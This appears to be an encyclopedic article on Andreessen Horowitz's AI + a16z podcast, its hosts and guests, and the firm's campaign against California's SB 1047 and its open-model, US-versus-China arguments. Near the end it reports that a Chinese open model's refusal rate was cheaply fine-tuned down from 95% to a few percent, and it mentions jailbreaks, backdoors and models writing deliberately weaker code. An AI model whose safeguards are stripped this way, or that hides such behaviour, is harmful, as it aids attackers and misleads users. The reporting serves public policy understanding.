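# AI + a16z: Andreessen Horowitz's AI podcast and its stance on AI regulation

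## What AI + a16z is and what its episodes cover

AI + a16z is a podcast about artificial intelligence that Andreessen Horowitz, a US venture capital firm with many AI investments, has published since April 2024. The firm is usually called a16z because its name has sixteen letters between the first a and the final z. In a typical episode, a partner at the firm talks for about forty minutes with the founder of a software company about how to build a product or find customers for it. Only one of the first 96 episodes is wholly about regulation. The show is still relevant to the debate over AI law because the partners who host it invest in AI companies, and some of them, such as Martin Casado, also argue in public about how the law should treat those companies.

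### The firm and its stake in AI rules

A venture fund raises money from outside investors, buys shares in young companies and earns its return by selling those shares after a few of the companies grow large. AI rules can raise or lower that return. Testing a model before release, or being liable for what other people do with it, takes time and money, and a startup has less of both than Google. Limits on publishing models would deprive startups of free models they build on instead of training their own. Other rules could help the firm. Duties that apply only to the largest developers spare their smaller rivals, and a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption) saves a startup from complying with many different state laws.

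The firm's founders have mostly stressed the drawbacks of regulation. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech", their name for startups. Johnston (2026), a critic, wrote in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm is spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy. He wrote that it helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend without limit, and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. His article, written for the Midas Project, surveys 18 of the firm's investments that the group picked as the "most notorious", so it is a poor guide to the firm's typical investment.

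The sums at stake seem to be growing. In August 2026, *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026) announced a larger effort to back companies as they scale. The same month, Casado argued on one of the firm's podcasts that software startups, once short of engineering capacity, are now short of capital. He said twenty people can now use a billion dollars effectively, according to 凤凰网's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conversation. If he is right, AI companies need investors like a16z more than earlier software companies did, and those investors stand to gain or lose more from each AI rule.

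### Open models

Much of the policy argument on the firm's shows concerns open models. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. Publishing them makes the model open, meaning anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Speakers on the podcast usually call such models "open source", a term from software. The term is imprecise here because developers often release weights without the data and code that produced them, and the firm's notes to an early episode mention a debate over "the actual definition of open".

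One effect of publishing a model's weights is that others can build on the model without paying to create it, though they still pay to run it. Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, said in October 2024 that independent researchers could "leverage the millions of dollars that the Llama team spent on pre-training". Llama is Meta's family of open models. Podfriend reproduces the show notes with his remark.

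The second effect is that a developer cannot recall downloaded copies or stop people from removing their safeguards. Nous Research, whose staff came on the show in September 2024, publishes the Hermes models, which the notes describe as "neutral" and free of guardrails. Its researchers also worried that Meta might stop publishing its models. "What if we don't get Llama 4?" asked Jeffrey Quesnelle, who called that prospect an existential threat to people who build on open models. The group responded with DisTrO, a method for training a model over the internet on many volunteers' computers.

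### The launch, and the firm's other shows

The firm released a two-minute trailer on 8 April 2024 and the first two full episodes on 12 April. In one, Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks discussed the market for language models in large businesses. Rao, who had sold a chip startup to Intel and a model-training startup to Databricks, spoke as a supplier to that market. The other episode was a panel on open source AI that the firm had convened in February, with Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, Percy Liang of Stanford and Midha. The panel's notes already made the case for openness, describing as "disconcerting" the idea of powerful models locked behind "enterprise licenses and corporate ethics".

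The launch post by a16z (2024) described a more practical purpose. The show would capture "our thinking on AI", from infrastructure to the use of language models in hiring. The planned topics included models, the tools for building with them, and cybersecurity, but not law. Despite the phrase "our thinking", the legal text under the post attributes views in the firm's podcasts to the individual staff members quoted, not to a16z Capital Management, the registered investment adviser. A partner's remark on the show is therefore the partner's own, unless the firm has published the same view in its own name.

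AI + a16z is one of about a dozen shows that a16z lists on its podcast page. The main one, The a16z Show, was called the a16z Podcast until late 2025 and has a separate feed. It covers technology broadly, including energy, genomics and space, and comes out several times a week. Play Podcasts' *The a16z Show* listed 1,030 episodes of it, more than ten times the AI show's total.

AI + a16z is easy to confuse with the firm's main show because some episodes appear on both. In May 2024, AI + a16z combined two old interviews from the main show, one with Arthur Mensch, who runs the French model developer Mistral. In December 2025, the main show re-aired an episode on AI coding with the partners Yoko Li and Guido Appenzeller and credited it to the "a16z Infra podcast", according to TuneIn's *The a16z Show*. This was the AI + a16z episode of 10 October under another name. "Infra" is the firm's infrastructure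 team, which supplies most of the hosts. The notes for several late-2025 AI + a16z episodes also point listeners to the main show, so some of those conversations may have run on both.

### Hosts and guests

Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm and former technology journalist according to his a16z staff page, presented many of the early episodes. He was usually joined by a partner who knew the guest's field. The episode notes last list him as a participant on 13 September 2024. His name appears intermittently in the credits until 23 May 2025, although Play Podcasts' *AI + a16z* still listed him as the publisher a year later.

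Partners increasingly led the interviews alone. Midha covered open models and research, Joel de la Garza security, Jennifer Li data and infrastructure, and Yoko Li and Matt Bornstein developer tools, though none kept strictly to those subjects. Midha last appeared in August 2025. Casado first appeared on 4 November 2024, when he interviewed the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, and he took part in 23 of the 70 episodes from that date to mid-May 2026, including several as the guest.

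These hosts are primarily investors. a16z's *AI's Capital Flywheel* (2026) lists, beside the episode, recent announcements of new investments that carry the names of Casado, de la Garza and Jennifer Li. The firm also supplies companies it has invested in with GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Midha described that program, called Oxygen, in an October 2024 episode.

Well over half of the guests are founders or chief executives of AI and software companies, and many of them run a16z portfolio companies. The notes to the spring 2024 episodes with Pinecone, Socket and Ideogram each link to a post titled "Investing in" the company. The notes to Fei-Fei Li's December 2025 episode describe Casado as an early investor in her company, World Labs. Three guests have come from OpenAI: its chief executive Sam Altman, a product lead for its coding agent Codex, and the head of its bug-finding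 agent Aardvark. David Soria Parra of Anthropic explained MCP, a protocol he helped create for connecting models to outside tools. Fewer guests are academics, and some of them, like Liang, also have companies.

The episode notes all carry the same disclosure, that a16z and its affiliates "may maintain investments in the companies discussed". The wording doesn't change with whether the firm owns part of the guest's company, so listeners have to look that up. The firm publishes a list of its investments but omits those whose issuers have not agreed to disclosure. Podfriend shows the "may maintain investments" sentence under episodes from 2024, but My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI + a16z* has the same notes without it, which suggests that the firm added it to older episodes later.

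No episode's notes describe a guest as a supporter of AI safety legislation, or mention anyone making the case for a law such as SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The closest is Altman, who told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, but the notes to his February 2026 episode cover OpenAI's business bets, its video generator Sora and how to evaluate models. Most guests came to talk about their products, and the notes don't mention their views on legislation. Still, someone who followed only this podcast would have heard several arguments against regulating models and, as far as the notes show, no guest arguing for it.

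### What the episodes are about

Play Podcasts listed 96 episodes up to 12 May 2026, totaling about 70 hours, with a median length of 41 minutes. The table counts each episode once by main subject, based on its title, or on its show notes where the title is unclear. It includes replays and feed drops (episodes of other podcasts republished on this feed).

| Main subject | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
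| Coding, developer tools and AI agents | 23 | How OpenAI built Codex (August 2025) |
| Models, research and evaluation | 21 | LMArena's rankings of models by user votes (May 2025) |
| Data, chips and other infrastructure | 17 | Nvidia's investment in Intel (January 2026) |
| Security | 13 | Risks of the Chinese model DeepSeek (February 2025) |
| Markets, company-building and investing | 12 | Whether AI spending is a bubble (February 2026) |
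| AI products for particular trades | 8 | Harvey's software for lawyers (February 2025) |
| Regulation | 1 | Regulating use or development (January 2026) |
| Trailer | 1 | April 2024 |

Some episodes could be classified differently, such as one on how AI agents should handle passwords, which is about agents as much as security. None of the doubtful cases changes the regulation row, which has one episode, about 1% of the total. In that episode, from 20 January 2026, Casado and two colleagues, Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault, discuss regulating uses of AI instead of its development. The count excludes a 2024 episode from the firm in which Midha explained SB 1047, because it appears on Harris's staff page but not in the listings of the AI + a16z feed.

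A looser test gives a larger share. The notes to seven episodes, about 7%, bring up government rules as a matter for discussion:

- the open source panel of April 2024
- the Mensch interview re-aired that May
- a talk in August 2024 with Ian Webster, whose company tests AI applications for weaknesses
- an interview with the technology chief of Sourcegraph, a coding company, in November 2025
- three episodes in January 2026: the one on regulation, one on chips that took in US and Chinese technology bans, and one in which Casado blamed regulation more than technical limits for holding back power and data centers

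The episode notes leave out passing remarks, so guests or hosts probably complain about laws in more episodes than the notes show. Even so, policy is a small part of the feed, and it does not appear in the notes for nearly sixteen months between the Webster and Sourcegraph episodes.

Safety comes up more often, but usually as a matter of security, such as leaked credentials, deepfake fraud, and users persuading chatbots to ignore their restrictions. Webster said he wanted to move the conversation from existential threats to "the here and now". Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, did discuss existential risk in a March 2026 interview, arguing that AI means empowerment instead.

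### Feed drops and the feed since May 2026

The Masad interview was a republished episode of *The Jack Neel Podcast*. Nine of the 96 episodes came from shows outside the firm. Seven of those ran between late January and mid-May 2026 and made up about a third of the year's output. Casado is the guest in five of the nine and Jennifer Li in two, so the feed had by then become partly a collection of the partners' appearances on other shows.

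On 19 May 2026, according to moon.fm, the feed carried a talk that cofounder Ben Horowitz had given at one of the firm's conferences. Liveradious's *AI + a16z* lists two later interviews without dates: George Fraser of Fivetran on access to customer data, and Will Bryk of Exa on search engines for AI agents. These bring the total to 99 titles. My Podcast Data counted 101 in early July 2026, and StationLM's *AI + a16z* listed 104 a month earlier. The feed's numbering skips 56 and 84, so the firm may have withdrawn two episodes that some listings still count.

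The Bryk interview is the latest episode named in any of these listings. The firm was still podcasting in August, when Casado talked about capital with his colleagues Erik Torenberg and Steven Sinofsky, but 凤凰网 did not say which show they were on. It is unclear whether AI + a16z was still releasing new episodes in December 2026.

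## 2024: the case for open models and the fight over SB 1047

In 2024 several guests and partners on AI + a16z argued that developers should be free to publish their models' weights, but they rarely discussed a particular law. The campaign against SB 1047, the California bill to regulate the largest models, took place on the firm's main show, in letters and on other people's podcasts, but it relied on the same view of what a model is.

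### The case for open models

The open source panel in April 2024 treated openness as a question of control. In the notes, which *Explore every episode of the podcast AI + a16z* reproduces, the firm asked who can innovate and whose "release schedules and guardrails" everyone else depends on. All four speakers had a professional interest in the answer. Zemlin and Baker led open source organizations, Liang had cofounded the AI company Together AI, and Midha invests in model developers. A week later, Midha added that many people want the privacy of using a language model without their data leaving their own device, and that open models let them.

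Arthur Mensch of Mistral made the claim most directly relevant to law. In an interview that AI + a16z repeated on 24 May, he said a language model is "not really different from a programming language". Because people can use either for good or ill, he wanted lawmakers to regulate the finished application rather than the model. Developers like Mistral would help by making their models controllable and supplying tools to measure safety. His plan works less well when the weights are open, because a criminal can download the model and use it without going through an application maker that the state can hold to account. Models also differ from programming languages in how much they can do for an unskilled user, such as writing a fraudulent message.

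Ian Webster, whose company tests AI applications, argued on 2 August that safety testing must be open to all developers, not only a few large labs. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Casado in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, said that even some supporters of SB 1047 had welcomed the release of Llama 3 because it gave more people a model to study.

The main objection to open models is that nobody can undo a release, even after finding a dangerous flaw. Changing a model also takes little data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill, cites OpenAI's statement that behavior begins to change after fine-tuning (further training on new data) with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as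 many. The gap suggests that starting to change a model's behavior takes little effort, though such a change is not the loss of every safeguard.

Casado replied with an example from computer security. In the internet's early years, people published tools such as Nmap and Metasploit, which find or exploit weaknesses in computers. Both criminals and defenders used them, and the authorities pursued the criminals. The precedent supports the view that publishing a dangerous tool can do more good than harm. It is weaker evidence for cases where defenders can't repair the damage afterwards, such as an attack with a biological weapon, which is the kind of harm SB 1047 addressed.

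### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The outline had been public for eight months when the Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. Midha nevertheless said the bill had "blindsided" founders, and Casado said its backers had kept it "pretty secret".

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a newly trained model was "covered" if it met two conditions. Its training had to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If C is the number of operations and p the price of one operation in dollars, the bill covered a model when

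C > 10^26 and p × C > 10^8.

The bill's two limits, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If computing becomes cheaper than that, a developer can exceed 10^26 operations and still not be covered by the bill, as long as the computing costs less than $100 million.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; crimes on that scale committed by a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of similar severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so the bill contained a limited test of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools.

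A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions, that set out how it would test for critical harm.
2. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep the results and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.
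3. Afterwards, it had to review its safeguards every year, hire an outside auditor from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. It defined a cluster by its fast data-center network, so this rule would not have applied to the scattered volunteers' computers that Nous Research described on AI + a16z that September. A large enough model trained on those computers could still have been a covered model.

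*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), AGORA's full copy of the bill, lets the attorney general sue over violations and lets an employee harmed by a breach of its whistleblower rules ask a court for a temporary injunction. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost a developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and later violations up to 30%. For a model just over the bill's threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. A court could add damages. To judge "reasonable care", it would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Injured people could still sue under existing law.

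Much of this wording dates from August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and presented them as responses to industry, academic and open source critics. The table compares the final bill with the 5 June version, which was in print when a16z began its public campaign.

| Provision | 5 June 2024 | As passed in late August |
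|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties based on training cost | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Another company fine-tunes the model | It becomes responsible above 25% of the original computing | It becomes responsible at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
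| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency under a new nine-member board |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 |

SC Magazine reported that Casado called the amendments "window dressing". That is fair if he meant that the bill still regulated models rather than their uses, but it is hard to reconcile with the removal of the perjury penalty, which the firm had attacked at length two weeks earlier.

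### The Harris–Midha episode and the replies

In *California's Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) discussed the bill on the firm's main show on 6 June. The firm published an edited transcript on 19 June. Wiener answered a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator on 1 July. He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Midha had spoken for himself, but on 2 August the firm made most of his points in its own name, in a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy.

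Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, argued that the threshold would soon cover many more developers because, as algorithms improve, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations will match the largest models of 2024. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that needs fewer operations falls below the threshold. His argument did fit the original bill, which also covered models of "similar or greater performance", but Wiener had just removed that clause, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The greater danger was that the bill would miss harmful models. The Assembly committee warned that if prices fell, such models might cost less than $100 million, and only the legislature could lower that figure.

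Growing budgets could still have brought more companies under the bill, and the firm had a better case on this point. Casado said some private companies he worked with would do $100 million training runs. Wiener's statement that startups "aren't covered" was too strong, since the bill's exemption depended on the cost of the model rather than the age of the company. The firm's evidence was mixed, though. In a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Ramaswamy pointed to startups that had raised well over $100 million, but the money a company has raised is not the computing cost of a single model. He also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but they had passed that number in their original training, and the bill applied it only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

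Midha's complaint that nobody had defined the cost of training was mostly out of date when the firm published it. He asked whether to count salaries, data and human feedback. The 5 June text counted only computing power at market prices, not salaries or data purchases. It did not specify whether earlier or failed runs counted, a question Casado raised again in August.

On misuse, Midha said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for the listed harms, and would be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies. He compared this to blaming a carmaker for the actions of a driver who had altered the car. The first claim is wrong. The bill asked for reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty, as Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, a critical account of the firm's campaign. The second claim has more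 merit. The bill did hold developers responsible for some modifications by others, and the Assembly committee doubted that anyone could guarantee a model would remain safe after extensive fine-tuning. The August amendments kept this duty but limited it to harms that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled".

Midha also warned of "jail time". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury requires a knowing lie and that an honest mistake about a model is not a crime. Ramaswamy countered that company officers would have to swear to vague estimates of risk, a reasonable worry until legislators removed the penalty in August. Wiener, too, overstated his case. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure, but the bill then let the state seek civil penalties even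 if no harm had occurred.

The argument about open models centered on the shutdown rule. If developers had to be able to switch off every copy of a model, they could never publish one. Wiener replied that the rule covered only copies under the developer's control, and the June amendments had already moved in that direction. Ramaswamy then found that the revised definition applied this limit to derivatives of a model but not to the model itself. The final text applied it to both. A harder problem was that, before publishing a model, a developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, knowing it could not correct them later. Releasing the weights of a covered model would therefore have carried more legal risk than selling access to it, and Casado thought Meta might stop releasing its models. That would have hurt startups that never trained a large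 model themselves.

Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Legal work is a heavier burden for a small covered developer than for Google. But the bill placed no duties on most small developers, and Ramaswamy wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about it, which would be odd if it served large companies so well.

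The firm also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Ramaswamy was right that the text did not contain those words, so a court might have had to decide whether the bill covered developers based elsewhere.

Midha proposed "zero liability at the model layer", along with punishment for malicious users and more spending on AI for defense. This went well beyond the objections to SB 1047. By Wiener's account, people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, and Midha's rule, taken literally, would end that. A company that learned in testing that its model could help someone make a weapon, and released the model anyway, would not be liable for the harm. Ramaswamy did not repeat the demand in the firm's letter, but wrote that any regulation should aim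 to reduce bad outcomes and not restrict innovation itself.

### The Macintosh example

In the published interview, the interviewer mistakenly described the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The same confusion of speed with total computation underlies the interviewer's later claim that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill. Midha called this "a great historical example", although he had just correctly explained that the number refers to all the operations used in training.

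At about 10^9 operations a second, a G4 would need 10^17 seconds, or roughly three billion years, to perform 10^26 operations. Even at a hundred times that speed, it would need thirty million years. The bill used a per-second figure, 10^20 operations, only in its definition of a computing cluster. That is 100 billion times the G4's speed.

The story seems to come from an older law. In the 1990s the US required licenses to export fast computers to certain countries, and it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ramaswamy cited this rule in the firm's letter and noted that an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second. This is a good example of how a fixed speed limit becomes outdated, but it has little bearing on SB 1047, because the same phone would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. The bill also set a minimum cost in dollars and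 required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027.

### Casado under questioning

Most of Casado's appearances on the subject were with friendly hosts. Sriram Krishnan, a colleague at the firm and a declared opponent of the bill, interviewed him in August in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. Casado argued mainly about marginal risk. He said that the early internet had brought new kinds of attack, such as the Morris worm, and lawmakers still chose light rules. Nobody had shown that AI posed a threat that existing software did not, he said, so there was no basis for a new law. Supporters could reply that this lack of evidence was a reason to pass the bill, which would have required developers to test for such threats before release.

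Labenz had tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release and found that it could carry out convincing spear phishing, a scam aimed at a particular person. He asked Casado whether Meta should bear any responsibility if it published a model that did this. Casado said no, unless Meta had trained the model for crime. He also said there was "no correlation between danger and compute". That is too strong, because more training has generally produced more capable models, including at harmful tasks. Wiener defended the threshold on more modest grounds, saying it spared developers from testing models of a size that had already proved safe enough.

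Casado made a partial concession on AI services that act by themselves. Labenz described products that phone a stranger and hold a whole conversation to pursue a goal the customer sets. He argued that the company selling such a service should make sure it refuses plainly criminal requests. "I think that's totally fair," Casado said, though he then spoke of products whose main use is crime. The concession fits his general view that the law should govern uses of AI. It does little to address open weights, where no company is running the service.

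### The veto and Casado's second thoughts

The legislature passed the final bill on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Midha had the opposite concern, that the bill would reach too many small developers. Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to the firm's position. But he was far from supporting zero liability, since he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

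By December Casado was uneasy about his part in the fight because he thought being a venture capitalist biased him. "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said at a Fortune event. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, reported that he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers instead. He still called SB 1047 the worst of the year's AI bills because it made developers liable, but he said such liability was "maybe" worth having for AI. Relying on academics would not remove investors from the debate entirely. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford as one of the experts he would work with, and Casado was an early investor in her company.

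## 2025: Chinese open models and the national-security argument

In January 2025, four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. In 2024 the firm's partners had mostly defended open models as good for startups and research. After R1 they increasingly defended them as a way for the United States to compete with China.

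### Two episodes on DeepSeek

The main show took up the rivalry first, on 6 February, when Sinofsky and Casado (2025) asked in *DeepSeek* whether R1 was America's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. The "alleged $5.6m cost" in the firm's notes covers only the final training run of the model underlying R1, not the research before it. Still, SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing, so an American company could have spent ten times DeepSeek's figure on such a model and published it without falling under the bill.

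AI + a16z treated DeepSeek as a security problem for the people using it. On 28 February Joel de la Garza interviewed three security specialists for *What DeepSeek Means for Cybersecurity* (Long, Ayrey and colleagues, 2025). Ian Webster discussed weaknesses in the model and how users could guard against backdoors (hidden behavior that a particular input sets off), jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) and censorship. The other two segments, on AI-written code and deepfakes, covered risks that models from any country can pose. There is nothing in the notes about American regulation or a ban on Chinese models.

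### "From 'Pause AI' to 'Build'"

By August the partners thought Washington had come to agree with them. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), an episode of the main show, described a shift from pausing AI to winning a race. In their account, "doomerism" had dominated the debate and caught technologists off guard, executive orders had chilled innovation, and China's rapid progress then helped change the narrative.

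China's progress explains only part of the shift. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal the summer before. Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the firm, who had interviewed Casado about SB 1047, had also become a White House adviser on AI by then.

Casado and Midha objected to people equating open models with nuclear weapons. According to getAbstract, a service that summarizes books and podcasts, that fear lay behind SB 1047. They wanted policy to rest on evidence and on experience of managing risk. The comparison is poor because a bomb has one use and a model has thousands, most of them harmless. But another difference hurts their case, because someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard, while someone who downloads a model needs only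 computers, which are easy to rent.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July, encouraging open models partly for their geostrategic value. According to a getAbstract summary, the partners approved of the plan's support for evaluation, meaning tests of what models can do and how they fail, but thought it did too little to involve universities. The summary names the wrong host, so its other details may also be wrong.

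The claim that regulation had held back American open models was a small part of the conversation. In a16z's published timecodes, the chapter on "The Chilling Effect & Global Competition" lasts 81 seconds, while the one on open source as a business strategy lasts nearly eight minutes.

### The Sourcegraph episode

Three months later the firm centered an AI + a16z episode on that claim. On 25 November Casado and Guido Appenzeller interviewed Beyang Liu, chief technology officer of Sourcegraph, a coding company that a16z has backed since 2021. In the episode notes, reproduced by Podfriend, the firm blamed "regulatory fear that killed American open-source development" for handing a basic layer of AI to Beijing. It added that every competitive open coding model Liu's team had tested traced back to a Chinese lab, and that US companies had "gone silent" after Llama 3.

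US companies also released open models in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 in April, and in August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019. The Chinese models may still have been better at coding, so Liu's test results could well be right.

The firm reran the interview on its main show in January. A narrator introduces a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) by saying Sourcegraph uses Chinese models because they "work better for what the company needs". The narrator says the danger lies less in the models than in American policy, which has made it "nearly impossible to compete in open source AI".

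Liu's explanation of how he chooses models has more to do with engineering. His coding agent, Amp, at first offered the most capable models available and charged for usage. His team then found that small, fast models could handle simple edits at a much lower cost, which made an ad-supported version possible. A company with those needs would look for cheap models that it can adapt, whatever the law was.

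Liu agrees with Casado on policy and wants one clear set of national rules for particular applications, rather than rules on models that address existential risk. He also said there was "absolutely no danger" that a model would acquire a mind of its own and try to kill its user. Liu's daily work with coding agents is good evidence about those agents, but it doesn't show what more capable systems will do. The case for safety laws also doesn't depend on a machine having a mind of its own, since SB 1047 was largely about people using models to cause mass harm.

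### Testing the argument

No single episode sets out the whole argument, but together they make one with three premises:

1. Open models spread the standards and influence of the country that produces them.
2. Rules on AI development, or fear of such rules, deter American companies from releasing open models.
3. Chinese companies fill the gap.

The conclusion is that rules on development harm American security.

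**Influence.** The Chinese government seems to accept the first premise. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China quotes a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", or making the technology hard to give up.

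It is less clear how hard a Chinese model is to give up. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer withdraws later versions. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it could take up to six months to replace a Chinese model built into a larger system, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Liu also said that an agent designed around one model may not work well with another. These are real difficulties, but they look small beside the committees' own comparison, the $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks.

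The models' behavior is better evidence of influence. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt referred to politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the committees' report. This supports the first premise but weakens another of the podcast's arguments, Mensch's 2024 claim that a model is much like a programming language, so the law should deal with applications. If training can leave political bias or security flaws in a model, lawmakers have a reason to look at how developers make it, too.

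There is little evidence for the second premise, deterrence. SB 1047 never became law, and Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest open model at the time, while the bill was before the legislature. SB 53, a narrower California law from September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them to publish model weights.

Casado's version of the claim is about uncertainty rather than any law in force. In the January 2026 AI + a16z episode on regulation, he said uncertainty "is keeping US companies from releasing open source models that are strong", and that academics and hobbyists therefore use Chinese ones, according to the transcript on StationLM. This is plausible, since a company might well hesitate to release a model because of a bill that could pass next year. OpenAI's return to open models two weeks after the Action Plan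 also fits his claim. But the claim needs an example of a company that held back a model for this reason, and neither the notes to the Sourcegraph episode nor its narrator gives one.

Later events also count against the claim that fear of regulation was the main obstacle for American developers. Federal policy had turned in favor of open models by mid-2025, yet the best American open model was only tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed in November 2026. State bills may have prolonged some of the uncertainty, but if the claim were right, American developers should have caught up more.

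Business strategy better explains why OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. They sell access to those models, and publishing the weights would let customers run them without paying. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argued that the United States had bet on frontier models, the most capable ones, and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Chinese developers have other incentives. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China describe them as running heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidized computing. The committees also accuse them of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities.

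American companies publish models when it suits their business. Nvidia, for example, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. It earns most of its money from the chips that train and run AI, so it gains when more companies run their own models.

**Filling the gap.** The third premise is largely true. Bot Mutiny noted that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the year before the committees' report. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one team can download a model many times without using it.

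The Economist reported in August 2025 that Casado estimated an 80% chance that a startup using open models was using a Chinese one. People often misquote this as 80% of all startups. If a quarter of startups used open models, 80% of those would be a fifth of all startups. That would not support the narrator of the Sourcegraph episode, who tells founders of AI startups in general that they are "probably writing your code on Chinese models".

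Users tend to give practical reasons for choosing Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", and the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China quoted this back to him in an April 2026 letter. That July, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, switched to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch. "It just seems snappier," he said in AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026).

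Even if all three premises held, a security case against rules on development would still have to weigh the benefit of American influence against the security risks of open models. The committees describe an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyber exploits by itself. It normally refuses about 95% of the requests it should refuse. Bot Mutiny reports that lowering that rate to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. An American open model with the same abilities might be just as easy to alter, and foreign attackers could download it too.

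### The House chairs' report

The two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They called American reliance on Chinese open models a security risk and cited three companies as examples. Airbnb runs versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. DoorDash reported using 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Chinese model. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" such models because of geopolitical risk.

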